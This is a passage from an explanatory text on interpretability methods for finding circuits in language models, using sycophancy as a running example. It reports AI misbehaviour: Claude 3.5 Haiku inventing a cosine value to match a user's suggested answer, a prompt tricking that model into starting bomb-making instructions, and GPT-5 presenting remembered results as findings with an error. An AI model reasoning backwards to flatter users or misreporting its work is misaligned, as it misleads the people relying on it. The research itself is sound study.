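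If the fourth run again gives +1.9, changing the late head's query is enough to explain the early head's effect. If the result stays at −2.5, the early head must affect the answer some other way. Wang and colleagues used this method to work backwards from the logits, finding first the name movers and then the heads that affect the name movers' queries.

The third run has to hold the other heads fixed, because the early head's signal could otherwise travel through one of them. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does not hold them fixed, so its scores include the effects of indirect routes and, as the paper acknowledges, do not establish that two heads communicate directly.

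Path patching can also show what triggers a backup. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared removing a group of retrieval heads entirely with removing only their direct input to the later backup heads. The backups contributed more after full removal, but about the same or slightly less when only the direct input was removed, so losing that input is evidently not enough to trigger them.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to test any set of paths at once. The paths that are important under a hypothesis receive the original prompt, and all others receive a different one. The less the output changes, the better the hypothesis. For the induction circuit in a two-layer model without MLPs, the standard two-head account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths it had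 omitted, in which first-layer heads also process the current token, raised the figure to 48.6%.

A narrower patch can separate where a head attends from what it copies. Patching a head's full output replaces both its attention weights and the value vectors they combine. Patching only the weights (the attention pattern) keeps the value vectors from the corrupted run.

Sun and colleagues did this for one head in layer 17 of a Llama-3 model. Restoring its full output raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.28 percentage points on average, and restoring only its attention pattern raised it by 42.10. Most of this head's effect therefore came from attending to the wrong option, and the information it could read from each option changed little. The same test on the late head in the helium example would show whether the user's opinion had shifted its attention from the helium option to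 the hydrogen one.

### The prompts define what the test can find

Patching finds only parts that respond to a difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds parts that respond to the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the original prompt finds parts that respond to the language. Neither comparison finds parts that behave the same on both prompts, even if the answer depends on them.

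A small change in the corrupted prompt can greatly affect which parts patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" in the Mary-and-John sentence with "Mary", they detected at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method.

Studies of sycophancy have used four main comparisons:

| Pair of prompts | What it holds fixed | What it isolates |
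|---|---|---|
| No opinion / wrong opinion | The question, the options and their letters | Everything from processing the user's sentence to choosing a different letter |
| No opinion / swapped labels | The question, the order and text of the options, and the absence of an opinion | How the model finds the letter of the correct answer |
| Correct opinion / wrong opinion | The question, the options, and the presence and wording of an opinion | The effect of which option the user names, and whether it is right |
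| Before / after content-free pushback | The question and the options | The effect of a second turn in which the user doubts the answer but names no other |

The first pair matches the behaviour most closely but changes several things at once. The final letter changes as well as the user's opinion, so heads that retrieve any answer will score highly, as will heads that carry the opinion. The corrupted prompt also has an extra sentence. Some heads may respond to that sentence whatever it says, and its tokens have no counterparts in the clean prompt to patch from. Sun and colleagues reduce this problem by putting a neutral sentence in the clean prompt where the persuasive passage would be.

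Swapping the labels is a control because it changes the letter without introducing an opinion. A head that matters in both of the first two comparisons probably helps to retrieve answers in general, so a head that matters only when there is an opinion is a better candidate for carrying that opinion. The control could still mislead, because a head that does both jobs would look like an ordinary retrieval head.

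This control works only if the model follows the change of labels. Chen and colleagues therefore keep a question only if the model tracks the correct answer through all three label swaps, and also when they swap the texts and leave the letters in place. This removes questions on which the model may have memorised a letter. Their results thus apply to questions the model answers robustly without intervention, and may not carry over to those on which it was already unsure.

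Comparing a correct opinion with a wrong one removes the extra-sentence problem, because both prompts contain the same sentence with a different letter. But the change affects both which letter the user names and whether the user is right. Averaging over many questions with evenly spread letters largely cancels the effect of the letter and leaves the effect of whether the opinion is true. Chen and colleagues argue that heads found this way, as in Pandey's study, probably reflect truthfulness and not the opinion itself. The comparison also misses any part that responds equally to correct and wrong opinions.

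In the pushback comparison, the later prompt also contains the model's first answer and another turn of conversation, and either might affect a head even if the user expressed no doubt. Chen and colleagues also run two-turn conversations in which the user rejects the first answer and proposes a specific alternative. These are a useful comparison because the format stays the same and the main difference is whether the user names an answer.

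## How are attribution and patching combined to find a whole circuit?

Patching tests one part or one connection at a time, so finding a whole circuit takes many tests and a plan for choosing them. Researchers first did this by hand, starting at the model's output and working backwards. Automated methods now run the same kind of search connection by connection, or use gradients to estimate the results of thousands of patches at once.

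### A circuit found by hand

The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small for the Mary-and-John task, indirect object identification. A typical prompt begins with Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right next word is "Mary". On such prompts, the model's logit for the right name is on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the repeated name. Wang and colleagues traced this difference to its source with path patching, using replacement values from a sentence with three unrelated names. A connection mattered if patching it made the logit difference fall sharply.

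The heads found in one round became the targets of the next:

| Connection patched | Heads found | Their role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Head to logits | 3 name movers | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Head to logits | 2 negative name movers | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Head to the name movers' queries | 4 S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Head to the S-inhibition heads' values | 2 duplicate token heads and 2 induction heads | Mark, at the second "John", where the first one was |
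| Head to the induction heads' keys | 2 previous token heads | Record which token came just before |
| Head to logits, with the name movers removed | 8 backup name movers | Take over the copying |

Three more heads with roles from this table bring the circuit to 26.

Patching shows only that a head matters, so the researchers ran more experiments to learn what each head does. To check that the name movers copy whatever they attend to, they took the residual stream at a name's position, applied only the matrices that determine what the head writes, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

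Something must also make the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". "Mary" comes before the second "John", so the key at its position cannot contain the information that "John" appears again. The researchers therefore looked for heads that affect the query at the last position, and found four in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads must normally suppress that attention, which is why they are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence.

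The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", where the duplicate token and induction heads have already marked the name as a repeat. These earlier heads mainly pass on where the name first appeared, not which name it is. Changing the position they recorded lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

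If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%.

The circuit on its own reproduces 87% of the model's logit difference, but it covers only attention heads. The researchers left every MLP running, and the model could not do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer.

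### The general procedure

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared several such studies and found that they followed the same steps. Applied to the helium question, the steps would be:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompt pairs and a metric. Here these could be sycophantic agreement, questions with and without the user's wrong opinion, and the logit difference between the two letters.
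2. Decide what counts as a part. The nodes could be whole heads and MLPs or single neurons, and each token position could have its own node.
3. Patch connections, working back from the output, and discard those that make little difference.
4. Work out what each remaining part does, and test that explanation.

The third step is the easiest to automate, because it repeats one test many times. How many times depends on the number of edges. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, gives the count for GPT-2 Small, treating each head's query, key and value as separate inputs. Number the layers b = 0 to 11. The heads in layer b can read from 1 + 13b earlier nodes: the token embedding, plus twelve heads and one MLP for every earlier layer. Each of these nodes has an edge to 36 head inputs, three for each of the layer's twelve heads. The layer's MLP reads from the same nodes and also from the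 twelve heads beside it. The output reads from all 157 nodes. Adding these up over the layers gives

31,320 edges into heads + 1,014 into MLPs + 157 into the output = 32,491

Wang and colleagues didn't have to test all of these, because in each round they chose one set of targets and ignored the rest. An automated method can't rely on such judgement, so it must either test every edge or estimate each edge's importance.

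### ACDC: removing one edge at a time

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, tests every edge. It measures the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Given a threshold τ, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store every part's output. Start with all edges in the circuit.
2. At the output node, take one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with the corrupted one.
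3. Compare the predictions with those of the full model. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then for every earlier node, back to the input.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. These edges covered all five component types in the circuit those researchers had identified.

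ACDC never restores an edge it has removed, so it can leave out part of the circuit. Suppose we want to explain the answer "hydrogen", so the clean run is the one with the user's opinion. Suppose also that two opinion heads form an OR gate, meaning that either one is enough to produce that answer. Removing the first head doesn't change the answer, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second then changes the answer, so ACDC keeps it. The circuit contains only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found that the order affected their results in one case.

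The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the metric. On the Mary-and-John task, ACDC never found the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference, because removing them makes the model better at the task. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very small thresholds.

### Attribution patching: estimating many patches at once

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every edge. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much cheaper approximation. Let M(a) be the metric as a function of one part's output a, with everything else about the corrupted run unchanged. Patching replaces the corrupted value a with the clean value a + δ. If M is close to a straight line between the two values, then

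M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + δ · ∇M(a)

The gradient ∇M(a) lists how fast the metric changes as each entry of a increases. Subtracting M(a) from both sides gives the estimated effect of the patch, which is the change in the activation times the gradient.

In the invented helium example, patching the early head raised the logit difference from −2.5 to +1.9, an effect of 4.4. Suppose the head's output has only two entries, which the patch changes from (2, 1) to (0, 1.5), and the gradient is (−2, 1). The estimate is (−2) × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5, close to the measured effect of 4.4.

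Attribution patching is fast because it needs only three passes to estimate every patch for a pair of prompts. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted values, and one backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train models, gives the gradients for all parts at once. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimated that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

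According to Nanda, attribution estimates are decent for small pieces such as a head's output, but poor for large ones such as the whole residual stream. He recommends using attribution to find candidates, which researchers should then check with real patching. Overestimates do little harm because this check will expose them. Underestimating an important part is worse, because nobody will check a part that scores near zero.

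### When the estimate is wrong

Attribution can give an important part a score of zero. Suppose the metric is M(a) = max(0, a − 1), which stays at 0 until a reaches 1 and then rises at the same rate as a. If a patch changes a from 0 to 3, M rises from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2. But M is flat at a = 0, so the gradient there is 0 and the estimate is 3 × 0 = 0.

At the other end, a = 3, the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 3 × 1 = 3, which is too high. A technique called integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the gradient along the path. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. In practice, researchers average over a few points. Five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3) give 2.4, and ten give 2.1.

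Attention heads can create flat regions like this. Suppose the late head in the helium example divides its attention between hydrogen and helium, and hydrogen's score is 7 higher. The softmax gives hydrogen 99.9% of the attention, and a small change in the scores barely alters that. If patching the early head lowers hydrogen's relative score by 10, hydrogen's share falls to about 5%, but the gradient predicts a fall of less than one percentage point. Attribution patching could therefore miss an opinion head that strongly affects the late head.

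Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways that attribution patching misses important parts, and proposed a fix for each. One is this saturation of attention. The other is cancellation, in which a part's positive and negative effects along different routes nearly cancel out in the estimate, so a small error can hide a real effect.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the error more generally. To a second approximation, the estimate leaves out

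½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, which describes how its slope changes. They found that most of the curvature comes from the later parts that respond to the patch, and not from the patched part itself. In the helium example, this would be the late head's softmax. Corrections based only on a neuron's own activation function had errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

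To fix this, they estimate all effects by attribution patching, flag those where the missing term is large relative to the estimate, and correct only the flagged ones. The correction takes one extra backward pass. For large patches, they split the path into several steps and correct each one, which cut the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. The steps matter in the max(0, a − 1) example because the metric has no curvature at a = 0, so a single correction there would add nothing.

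### From parts to edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, put corrupted values into the clean run, as ACDC does. Let z be the sending part's output in the clean run and z′ its output in the corrupted run. The score of the edge to a receiving part is

(z′ − z) · (gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input)

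A receiver's input is a sum of its senders' contributions, so the gradient at that input applies to each of them. In GPT-2 Small, the outputs of 157 senders and the gradients at 445 inputs are enough to score all 32,491 edges. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

In three tasks where researchers had already found circuits by hand, EAP recovered the known edges better than ACDC overall. This was surprising because its scores were not very accurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in real patching results and tended to be about twice as large. EAP may still rank the most important edges near the top, which is enough to recover a circuit. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone.

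EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its metric. Before any patch, the divergence between the model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is zero and every edge scores zero.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addressed this and other flat regions with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. EAP-IG blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in different proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. Five blends are usually enough, so it takes about five times as much compute as EAP. The average gave the exact effect for max(0, a − 1), but it may not do so here, because a part's output need not move in a straight line as the blend changes. Another version blends the outputs of each layer instead, which follows the straight line more closely, but the compute it needs grows with the number of layers.

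Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 Small by checking how well each circuit reproduced the model's behaviour by itself. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on all six. The gap was widest for tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". EAP's circuit failed completely at this until it had 1,000 edges. One reason was that EAP gave a low score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, on which much of the model's later processing depends. A circuit can contain most of the right parts and still not work because one connection is missing.

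EAP-IG worked better because it ranked the few most important edges more accurately, though its estimates of each edge's effect weren't consistently closer to the true size. On the Mary-and-John task, its circuits still reached only about 60% of the full model's performance when it used the logit difference, while circuits built from real patching scores passed 80%.

### Learned masks

ACDC judges each edge given the removals made so far, and EAP judges each edge as if all the others were intact. Learned masks instead adjust all edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, give every edge a number m between 0 and 1 and let it carry the mixture

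m × clean value + (1 − m) × corrupted value

The model's weights stay fixed. Training changes only the mask, aiming to keep the predictions close to those of the full model while bringing as many values of m as possible to 0. At the end, the researchers round each value to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit.

This takes more memory than the other methods because each part receives a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the model must store every output separately instead of keeping a single residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues used 32 high-end GPUs to apply the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has about 3.9 million edges. They found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluates expressions such as "(not False) and True" with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model.

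Training optimises the circuit to reproduce the right predictions, so a mask might select a combination of parts that works but that the model doesn't normally use. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by running an earlier masking method on a network whose trained weights they had reset. The method could still partly imitate the reset network's output on the task, which suggests that masking is somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that do not exist. However, Bhaskar and colleagues' method recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers whose programs they knew. A newer mask-based method, *IBCircuit* (2026), recovered the hand-made circuit for the Mary-and-John task better than ACDC, but did worse on the greater-than task.

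Bhaskar and colleagues also timed three methods on a varied set of Mary-and-John sentences, with each method removing 96.6% of GPT-2 Small's edges:

| Method | Main cost for 32,491 edges | Time for 200 examples | Divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | A forward pass for every edge | 5 hours 13 minutes | 0.92 |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | 21 seconds | 3.47 |
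| Edge Pruning (learned mask) | A fixed number of training steps | 46 minutes | 0.25 |

Picking one of the two names at random gives a divergence of 0.69, so only Edge Pruning's learned mask did better than guessing at this size. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning took 51 minutes and EAP took more than three hours, because EAP processes every example, while Edge Pruning trains its mask for the same number of steps however many examples there are.

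EAP performs far worse than ACDC here, although Syed and colleagues titled their paper "Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery". The two studies measured different things. Syed and colleagues counted the edges EAP shared with hand-made circuits, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether the circuit still gave the model's predictions.

### How the methods compare now

The most systematic comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which uses fixed models, tasks and prompt pairs. Its main score for circuits, CMD, is the average gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. The table shows CMD for six of the eleven combinations of model and task.

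| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, colours | Llama-3.1 8B, colours | Llama-3.1 8B, easy science | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
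| EAP-IG, blending layer outputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | – |

"Names" is the Mary-and-John task. "Colours" is a multiple-choice question whose answer is in the prompt, such as the colour of a box. The science questions also have four choices, but the model has to rely on what it learned in training. A dash means the method required too much compute to run.

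EAP-IG with blended prompts did best on average across all the combinations, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for circuit discovery, recommends EAP-IG as its default. But on science questions, the closest to the helium example, it did no better than plain EAP. All methods were also less accurate at finding the circuit for hard science questions than the circuit for names. Results on the Mary-and-John task may therefore overstate how well these methods would find a sycophancy circuit.

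Real patching, which EAP only approximates, did much worse than EAP on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they lacked the computing power to run patching on as many examples, and because the effect of removing one edge doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing many together. The second problem would remain even with unlimited computing power.

Methods that choose whole heads and MLPs did far worse than those that choose edges. For Llama on science questions, their best score was 0.67, close to random. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because MIB counts a chosen head as if it included all its outgoing edges. The gap is still a reason for caution about circuits in the looser sense, which are only lists of important heads.

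MIB also averages over the proportion of edges kept, so circuits with more than a tenth of the edges determine nine tenths of the score. In GPT-2 Small, a tenth is over 3,200 edges, too many to examine by hand. MIB did not test ACDC, and the ranking may be different for small circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared ACDC's circuits with EAP-IG circuits of the same size. In the four larger models it studied, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to match ACDC.

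In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used MIB for an open competition. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The entries mostly improved on existing methods by combining them or choosing edges more carefully.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, started a learned mask from EAP-IG scores, then averaged the trained mask's scores with those of EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. They compared this method with EAP-IG on CMD and on CPR, which is the circuit's average performance relative to the full model. A circuit that behaves exactly like the model has a CPR of 1. On three combinations of model and task, the method matched EAP-IG's average CMD of 0.03 and raised CPR from 1.59 to 1.83.

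Higher CPR counts as better in MIB, but a score of 1.83 means that the circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the model did. A circuit can do this by leaving out parts that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. In a study of sycophancy, the equivalent would be a circuit that includes the heads carrying the user's opinion but omits those that counteract it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows how far CPR and CMD can diverge. A rival method, MAttr, had a higher CPR than the paper's own method, mostly because its circuits overshot the model's performance. But when 1 − CMD was summed over twelve combinations, the paper's method scored 9.1 out of a possible 12 and MAttr scored 1.0.

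A second team resampled the training examples, discarded edges whose scores kept switching between positive and negative, and used an optimisation method to choose the final set. It had some of the best CMD scores in the competition, such as 0.01 for Qwen on the Mary-and-John task, but scored 0.45 for Llama on the colour questions, where plain EAP had scored 0.09. The third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. This worked very well for GPT-2 Small on names (0.02), but poorly for Qwen on the same task (0.57). No method is reliably best, and the settings also matter. Mahale found that when the settings varied within reasonable limits, the circuits that EAP and related methods produced for one task typically shared only 4% of their edges.

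### Explaining what the parts do

Each of these methods returns a list of edges but doesn't explain what they do. Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region of their 1,041-edge circuit. For the Mary-and-John task, an automated method might select head 8.6 and its connection to a name mover, but it would not show that the head passes on the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues established that by forming a hypothesis and designing new prompts to test it.

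In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this work. They used 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, so they had the right explanation for each of the 163 parts in the models' circuits. One model reads a list of letters and computes what fraction so far are "x". An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks.

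The agent received the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each part, it examined attention patterns and activations, proposed a role, and wrote code to test that role by ablation or patching. If the test contradicted the proposal, the agent tried again. It then assigned the part to one of five categories and described its role. It also inferred what the whole circuit does.

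| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right category for the part | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The category scores are less impressive than they look, because 72 of the 163 parts belong to one category, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a harder test, and Khan and colleagues used the lower of two language models' grades for each one. The circuits were also very small, averaging about two parts, whereas Wang and colleagues had to explain 26 heads.

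With the stronger models, the agent's first hypothesis was usually consistent with its observations. Most failures came later, when the agent planned an incomplete test, wrote code that didn't run, or stopped before settling the question. Newer models may well do better, especially at coding.

Khan and colleagues also tested two of the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the circuit's ten parts correctly, and GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly. Other researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so the agents might have remembered some of the answers.

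*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* shows that this risk is real. When asked about the Mary-and-John circuit, GPT-5 described the main groups of heads from memory, without running any experiments. It also wrongly said that the S-inhibition heads directly suppress the logit of "John". According to Wang and colleagues, those heads act on the name movers' attention.

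## Should a circuit be made of heads, neurons or features?

Attention heads and MLPs are convenient units for a circuit because the architecture defines them, but one head or MLP can do several jobs. In the helium example, the late head retrieves the right letter when the user gives no opinion and the wrong one when the user does. A diagram of heads and MLPs can therefore be correct without showing what information passes between them. Many researchers use smaller units instead, either single neurons or learned "features", and they disagree about which are better.

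### Splitting activations into features

A neuron is one entry of the long vector inside an MLP. It adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Ideally, a neuron would be active for only one concept, such as the colour blue. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and affects the model's behaviour for both.

The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Three concepts can share two neurons, for example, if their patterns are

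(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron responds to all three concepts, but we can still tell them apart. If the second concept is present, the dot products of the activations with the three patterns are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the second concept. This works if few concepts are present at once, but if all three are present, their patterns cancel out.

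A sparse autoencoder tries to find such patterns without knowing them in advance. It is a small network that converts a vector of activations x into a much longer list of feature activations a, then rebuilds x from that list:

a = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Da

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the columns of D, which have a fixed length, are the features' patterns. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise

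|x − x̂|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for sycophantic praise. When they raised its activation far above normal, the model lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". This shows that the feature can cause flattery, but not that the model's ordinary flattery depends on it. The researchers also didn't trace a circuit for giving up correct answers.

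Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that features of this kind are hard to connect into circuits because each one typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They instead used a transcoder, which reads an MLP's input and predicts its output through sparse features. A researcher can then trace a circuit through those features rather than through individual neurons.

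### How to build an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built on transcoders to trace how a model chose a particular token. Their method produces an attribution graph, a query-level circuit whose nodes are mostly features. In one example, they trace how an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

They begin by training a cross-layer transcoder. Its features at each layer read the residual stream there and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP at layer k is

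ŷₖ = D₁,ₖa₁ + D₂,ₖa₂ + … + Dₖ,ₖaₖ

where aⱼ holds the activations of the features at layer j, and Dⱼ,ₖ holds the vectors they write at layer k. Because one feature can write to many layers, the graph does not need a chain of near-identical features. For one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 in a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer.

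Putting these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest predictions.

A 50% match is too low for studying a particular answer, so researchers adjust the replacement model to each prompt. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation scale at their values from the original run. The adjusted model then reproduces the original's output exactly. These adjustments guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

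With attention and normalisation frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions, which are the edges of the graph. An edge's strength is the source feature's activation times a weight that combines every direct route through the residual stream and the frozen heads. For example, a "Digital" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say D" feature contributes 2 to that feature's input. If other features contribute 1.5 and an error node contributes −0.3, the total input is 3.2. The "say D" feature's activation is then 3.2 if that is above its threshold, and zero otherwise.

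Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute size of each edge and scale the sizes of the edges entering each node so that they add up to one. Multiplying these shares along a path gives the path's influence. If a feature supplies half the input to a second feature, which supplies 40% of the input to the output, the path's influence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The researchers add up the influence of all the paths from each node to the output, then remove the nodes and edges with little influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and cuts the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only 20%. Finally, they group similar features by hand.

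The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by intervening on that model. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group of features weakened the "say DA_" group, as expected from the graph. Across many pairs of features, the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature.

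Predictions about effects many layers later are less reliable. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and in the adjusted replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). The differences grew with each further layer.

### What frozen attention hides

An attribution graph shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended to the position that information came from. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers with (B), 1945. The graph mainly shows that a feature for text following "(b)" promotes the answer "B", and it leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers looked further and found three "correct answer" features that mattered in interventions,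 but they could only guess how these features steer attention.

The same gap would probably appear in the helium example. If the user's opinion makes the late head attend to the hydrogen option, the graph would connect that option to the answer "B" and could omit the user's sentence. The graph might look much the same when "B" is correct. This is a realistic concern because, in the study of persuasion by Sun and colleagues, most of one head's effect came from where it attended.

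Freezing attention can also change the result of an intervention. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied a prompt that tricks Claude 3.5 Haiku into starting to give bomb-making instructions. After one sentence, the model begins a refusal with "However". The researchers zeroed the features that mark a new sentence. With attention frozen, the model still refused, but mostly without the "However". When attention could respond to the change, the model kept complying.

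In principle, the method could cover attention too. Each attention score's query and key are both approximately sums over features, so the score splits into a term for each pair of features. But with about a hundred active features at each position, each head has about 10,000 of these terms for every pair of positions.

### Working backwards from the user's answer

The same study by Lindsey and colleagues contains the closest case to sycophantic agreement in a production model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply cos(23423) by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot directly compute this cosine, but in its written reasoning it gave the value as 0.8, which makes the answer exactly 4.

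The model could have obtained 0.8 by rounding the true cosine, which is about 0.755, but the attribution graph suggests that it worked backwards from the user's "4". Features for that "4" and for dividing by 5 activated a group labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", which promoted the digit 8. When the model instead had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it computing the root of 64.

The researchers then inhibited each group of features in the original model. Inhibiting the "4", "5" or "divide by 5" features moved the response away from 0.8. Inhibiting any group also weakened the later groups, but this is weaker evidence because the procedure holds the model's activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects before that layer agree with the graph.

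They also varied the user's suggestion. On the cosine question, the model's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. On the square-root question, it always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This is good evidence that the model used the hint when it could not do the calculation. However, the model had no correct answer to abandon on the cosine question, so this case does not show how a user's opinion overrides a correct answer.

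Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and had a clear guess about the result before they started. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The graph also does not explain why the model attended to the user's answer, because attention is frozen in the analysis. The researchers suggest that features for sycophancy or for using hints might be involved.

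### Are features better than neurons?

Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with the model's own neurons, ignoring neurons whose activation fell below a threshold. Features did substantially better on all their measures, which helps justify the extra work of training a transcoder. Other groups have also found the approach useful. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions of attribution graphs by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

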